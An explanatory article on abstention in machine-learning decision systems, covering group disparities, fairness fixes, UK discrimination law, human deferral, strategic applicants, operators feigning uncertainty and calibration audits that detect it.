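Abstaining cuts the overall error rate on answered claims from 10% to 3.75%, but raises it for newcomers from 20% to 22.5%. This increase isn't visible in the overall rate because nine in ten answered claims come from established customers.

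B answers few newcomers because its model was trained on few claims like theirs and seldom assigns them high confidence. The error rate among the newcomers it does answer rises because the model's confidence is a poor guide to which of their claims it will get wrong. Of the 120 newcomers' claims that B withholds, A got 98 right and 22 wrong. Withholding 120 at random would have caught about 24 errors.

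The newcomers are still better off in one respect, since B gives them 18 wrong answers instead of 40. But 120 of them are waiting, and the answers the rest receive are slightly more likely to be wrong.

### Confident mistakes

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. They used five datasets in which a misleading clue often accompanies the right answer. In one, a set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

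As the models abstained more, average accuracy on the answered cases rose in all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy did not always benefit. When the model sorted celebrity photographs by hair colour, that group's accuracy fell. On three other datasets it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth dataset, made up of sentence pairs, the group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

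To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the cases with margins closest to zero, whether positive or negative. If a group's margins follow a bell curve centred above zero, wrong answers disappear faster than right ones and accuracy improves. If the curve is centred below zero, meaning the model is wrong on more than half of the group, right answers disappear faster and accuracy falls. The newcomers have a different problem, because A is right on 80% of their claims. Their curve is lopsided, with a long tail of very confident mistakes.

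Jones and colleagues also compare each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but spreads them without regard to group. Under this comparison for B, newcomers would get about 137 right answers and 12 wrong ones, a selective risk of 8% instead of 22.5%. The real classifiers they tested also did substantially worse than this comparison for the worst group.

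### Fixes that work on one dataset

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) proves that every group gets the same coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. The paper measures the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus that of the least-answered group. B's gap is 40 percentage points.

They tested three image models on pictures of birds against matching backgrounds and mismatched ones, such as a waterbird on land. At a target coverage of 80%, the gaps were 13 to 22 points when the score was the top answer's lead over the runner-up. Using the top answer's raw score instead cut the gaps to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate on answered pictures by about 2 points.

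On a second dataset, of everyday objects in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one model, it was no better than mixing random numbers into the original score. Random mixing is a useful minimum standard because a purely random score spreads abstentions equally across everyone but doesn't help the operator identify wrong answers. An insurer that adopts a fairness fix developed on someone else's data therefore has to test it again on its own data.

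The people left undecided may also share a medical condition rather than a background. Pesenti and colleagues trained deferral systems on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which belonged to the rarer class. When the systems deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail*, deferring the least confident 30% of cases greatly improved results on the rest, largely by removing patients with small tumours. Two thirds of the deferred cases had less than 5 millilitres of tumour.

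### Does sending cases to people make discrimination worse?

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026) that abstention can create unlawful discrimination even if nobody intends it. Their main example is a UK lender that withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers. Applicants from groups with little credit data get uncertain predictions more often. They therefore wait longer, and their results depend more on which officer they get, even if they are as creditworthy as other applicants.

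Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and a lender generally cannot justify it. Sargeant and colleagues think a confidence threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination. Uncertainty depends on data quality, sample size and the model as well as on who the applicant is, so it is not a close enough stand-in for race.

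They consider indirect discrimination the more plausible claim. It has three stages:

1. The applicant identifies a rule that the lender applies to everyone, in this case the threshold.
2. The applicant shows that the rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, such as longer waits and less consistent decisions.
3. The lender has to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as avoiding wrong decisions.

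The lender's difficulty is the third stage, where a court would ask about less discriminatory alternatives. The alternatives Sargeant and colleagues list are recalibrating the model, setting a separate threshold for each group, and showing the officer the prediction with a warning. Separate thresholds look risky under the same Act, since the lender would be treating people differently because of their group. If simple recalibration would have removed the disparity, the lender's case is even weaker.

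Public bodies have a further duty to investigate. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, and the claimant did not have to prove that it was.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning, which they call "selective friction". The officer always sees the prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Everyone goes through the same process, and the officer keeps whatever information the prediction contains. But they admit that nobody has shown that this leads to better decisions. An officer might treat the flag as a reason to reject someone the model had approved with low confidence.

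They also cite research that counts against their own proposal, in which most human overrides of a prediction were no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. The people making those overrides had seen the prediction, as they would with a yellow flag. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court required written warnings about reoffending scores, but Sargeant and colleagues also doubt that such warnings make judges sceptical of the scores.

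### The case for deferral

Whether deferral hurts a group depends on how well reviewers handle that group's cases. The table shows the share of claims the insurer decides correctly if a reviewer decides every claim on which B abstains.

| | Established customers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| System A, no reviewer | 92.5% | 80% |
| B with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time | 97.5% | 85% |
| B with a reviewer who is right 75% of the time | 96% | 76% |

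With the better reviewer, both groups gain 5 percentage points, even though B's own answers to newcomers became less reliable. With the weaker reviewer, overall accuracy still rises from 90% to 92%, but newcomers would have done better with A. A reviewer improves results for a group only by being more accurate than the answers B withheld, which were 82% correct for newcomers but only 40% correct for established customers.

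Deferral also protects reviewers from bad suggestions. The laptop-and-jacket experiment gave a rough rule that showing a suggestion helps only if it is right more than about 79% of the time. A yellow flag might therefore help newcomers slightly but badly harm established customers, because the answers withheld in their cases were mostly wrong.

Operators can also reduce the disparity itself. When Jones and colleagues trained models to have similar accuracy in every group, abstaining improved accuracy for the worst-performing group too, but the training data had to record each person's group. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) developed a method that uses only unlabelled data to adjust an existing classifier to meet a fairness constraint and a chosen abstention rate. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), they also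 showed that some fairness criteria, such as equal rates of each type of error across groups, can be impossible to meet unless the classifier is allowed to abstain.

Abstaining does not automatically make a system fairer. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty and fairness methods, models that could abstain made fewer errors, but in one comparison models that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) points out that deferring less is also risky, because the system may then rely on predictions from an unreliable model.

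The evidence seems to favour deferring cases to a human reviewer whose accuracy has been measured over forcing the system to answer or using a reviewer whose accuracy is unknown. UK data protection law gives companies little reason to measure reviewers' accuracy. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the law's safeguards for automated decisions apply only if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Sargeant and colleagues warn that a company could add a reviewer who approves everything, mainly to avoid those safeguards.

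### Applicants who know the rule

People may change what they submit if they know that the system can abstain. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models this as a game in which the decision-maker announces its rule and applicants then respond. Applicants can, at a cost, change how they appear to the system without changing their actual qualifications. One of the paper's examples is a job seeker who lies on a CV.

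In the worked case, each applicant has a true score x, spread evenly between −2 and 2, and those above 0 are qualified. Presenting a false score z lowers the applicant's utility by γ(z − x)², so a larger γ penalizes exaggeration more. Acceptance adds 1 to the applicant's utility, and rejection or abstention adds nothing, so nobody exaggerates by more than K = 1/√γ. The system accepts scores of T or more, rejects scores of −T or less, and abstains in between.

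Suppose K is 1. If the system never abstains, T is 0, and every applicant with a true score between −1 and 0 presents a score of 0 and is accepted. These unqualified applicants make up a quarter of all applicants. If T is 1, an unqualified applicant would have to exaggerate by more than 1 to be accepted, which costs more than acceptance is worth. The same applicants therefore present their true scores and get "cannot conclude". If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.2, the decision-maker's average cost per applicant falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

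Half of all qualified applicants, those with true scores between 0 and 1, now have to exaggerate to get a decision at all. Someone with a true score of 0.1 incurs a cost of 0.81 to obtain a benefit of 1. The decision-maker's cost of 0.05 doesn't include these costs to applicants.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that a decision-maker using the best abstention rule does at least as well as one who cannot abstain, whatever the costs, because never abstaining is one of the available rules. The result doesn't cover an insurer that picks a bad threshold, which could do worse than if it never abstained.

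The deterrent effect also depends on exaggeration being difficult. In the worked case, it holds while K is no more than 2. If K is 3 and abstentions carry a small penalty, fewer unqualified applicants exaggerate, but those who do exaggerate so much more that the total rises. Above 4, anyone can present any score, and abstention no longer helps. These results assume a single evenly spread score, a fixed classifier and applicants who cannot improve their actual qualifications. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) extends the problem to several classifiers in a row, and its simulations suggest that a rule that reacts very strongly to uncertainty can hurt some applicants.

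### Feigned uncertainty

Operators can also abuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a dishonest lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without rejecting them. It alters its model to be less confident about those people, so the system sends them all to a slow and demanding review, and many give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the lender can say it was being careful. Rabanser and Papernot call this "strategic abstention".

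An accuracy test will not catch it, because the model's top answers stay the same. In an experiment with loan data, the researchers targeted applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the dataset. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after. Accuracy on the targeted applicants also hardly changed, at just under 94%.

But the altered model is badly calibrated. It might, for example, state 60% confidence on applications that it gets right 94% of the time. The audit in *Confidential Guardian* looks for such gaps:

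1. An auditor supplies reference cases with known answers.
2. The lender runs its model on them and sorts the results into bands by confidence.
3. In each band, the audit compares average confidence with actual accuracy.
4. The model fails if the difference in any band exceeds a limit set in advance.

Checking every band is important when the target is small, because a 34-point gap that affects 2% of cases adds less than 1 point to the average gap. In the loan experiment, the average rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points, while the gap in the affected band was 11 points.

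A lender could also try to cheat the audit by reporting false confidence scores. To prevent this, the lender has to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to let the auditor verify that the scores came from the lender's model without seeing the model.

The audit works only if the reference cases include enough of the targeted people, and an auditor may not know whom to include. A milder reduction in confidence is harder to detect, though less useful to the lender. A model can also be badly calibrated without any cheating, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as confirmation of cheating. The proof takes 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model but up to about five and a half minutes for the image models.

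A lender could also leave the model unchanged and apply a higher confidence threshold to the people it wants to avoid. The confidence scores would be unaltered, so a calibration audit would not detect the different threshold.

### Accuracy without coverage

The easiest way to abuse abstention is to raise the confidence threshold, publish the accuracy on the remaining cases and not mention how many remain. An operator can do this without changing the model.

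*A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* reports the accuracy of one breast cancer model at four levels of coverage, so a seller could choose which of the four figures to quote.

| Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases | Right answers as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.7% | 79% |
| 70% | 88.6% | 62% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 47% |
| 30% | 96.2% | 29% |

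A seller could truthfully advertise the model as 79% or 96% accurate. The researchers published all four figures, so readers can see that at 96% accuracy the model leaves seven in ten patients without an answer.

Coverage alone may not be enough. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, accuracy on one set of digestive tract images rose from 68% to 85% when the model answered only the quarter of images it was most confident about. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images. Among the images it answered, the model still missed 39% of the abnormal ones, and the experts who received the other three quarters had to do most of the remaining work of finding abnormalities.

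### What would expose each problem

The insurer's record for the hail claim has most of the fields needed to find these problems. It lacks the customer's group and a copy of each version of the claim the customer submitted.

| Problem | Log fields | Figures to publish |
|---|---|---|
| One group gets fewer decisions | Outcome, group | Coverage for each group |
| One group's answers are less reliable | Outcome, final resolution, group | Selective risk for each group, next to its coverage |
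| Reviewers serve one group worse | Best candidate answer, final resolution, times, group | Reviewers' accuracy, waiting times and unresolved cases for each group |
| Applicants adjust what they submit | Submitted versions, confidence, threshold | Error rate just above the threshold |
| The operator feigns uncertainty | Best candidate answer, confidence, final resolution | Calibration in each confidence band, from an outside audit |
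| The operator applies a higher threshold to some people | Threshold in force, group | Every threshold in use and the number of people under each |
| The operator hides its coverage | Every case received, including those rejected at intake | Coverage next to accuracy |

The table should include unresolved cases because a dishonest operator can avoid checks by never finishing its reviews. Until someone decides the deferred applications, nobody can show that the answers the model withheld were right.

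Few published tests report such figures. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) says that fairness benchmarks for medical imaging don't consider deferral or workload. Recording people's demographic groups also creates a privacy risk. Leaving this information out doesn't fully remove the risk, because a lender's pattern of deferrals can itself leak it, according to *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*.

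Figures for small groups should be reported with the number of cases. Sahoo and colleagues don't report a group's error rate if the system answered fewer than 25 of its cases. B answered 80 claims from newcomers and got 18 wrong, so the 95% interval for their selective risk runs from about 15% to 33%. That includes the 20% error rate they had under A, so the insurer would need more claims to establish that abstaining had made B's answers to newcomers less reliable.
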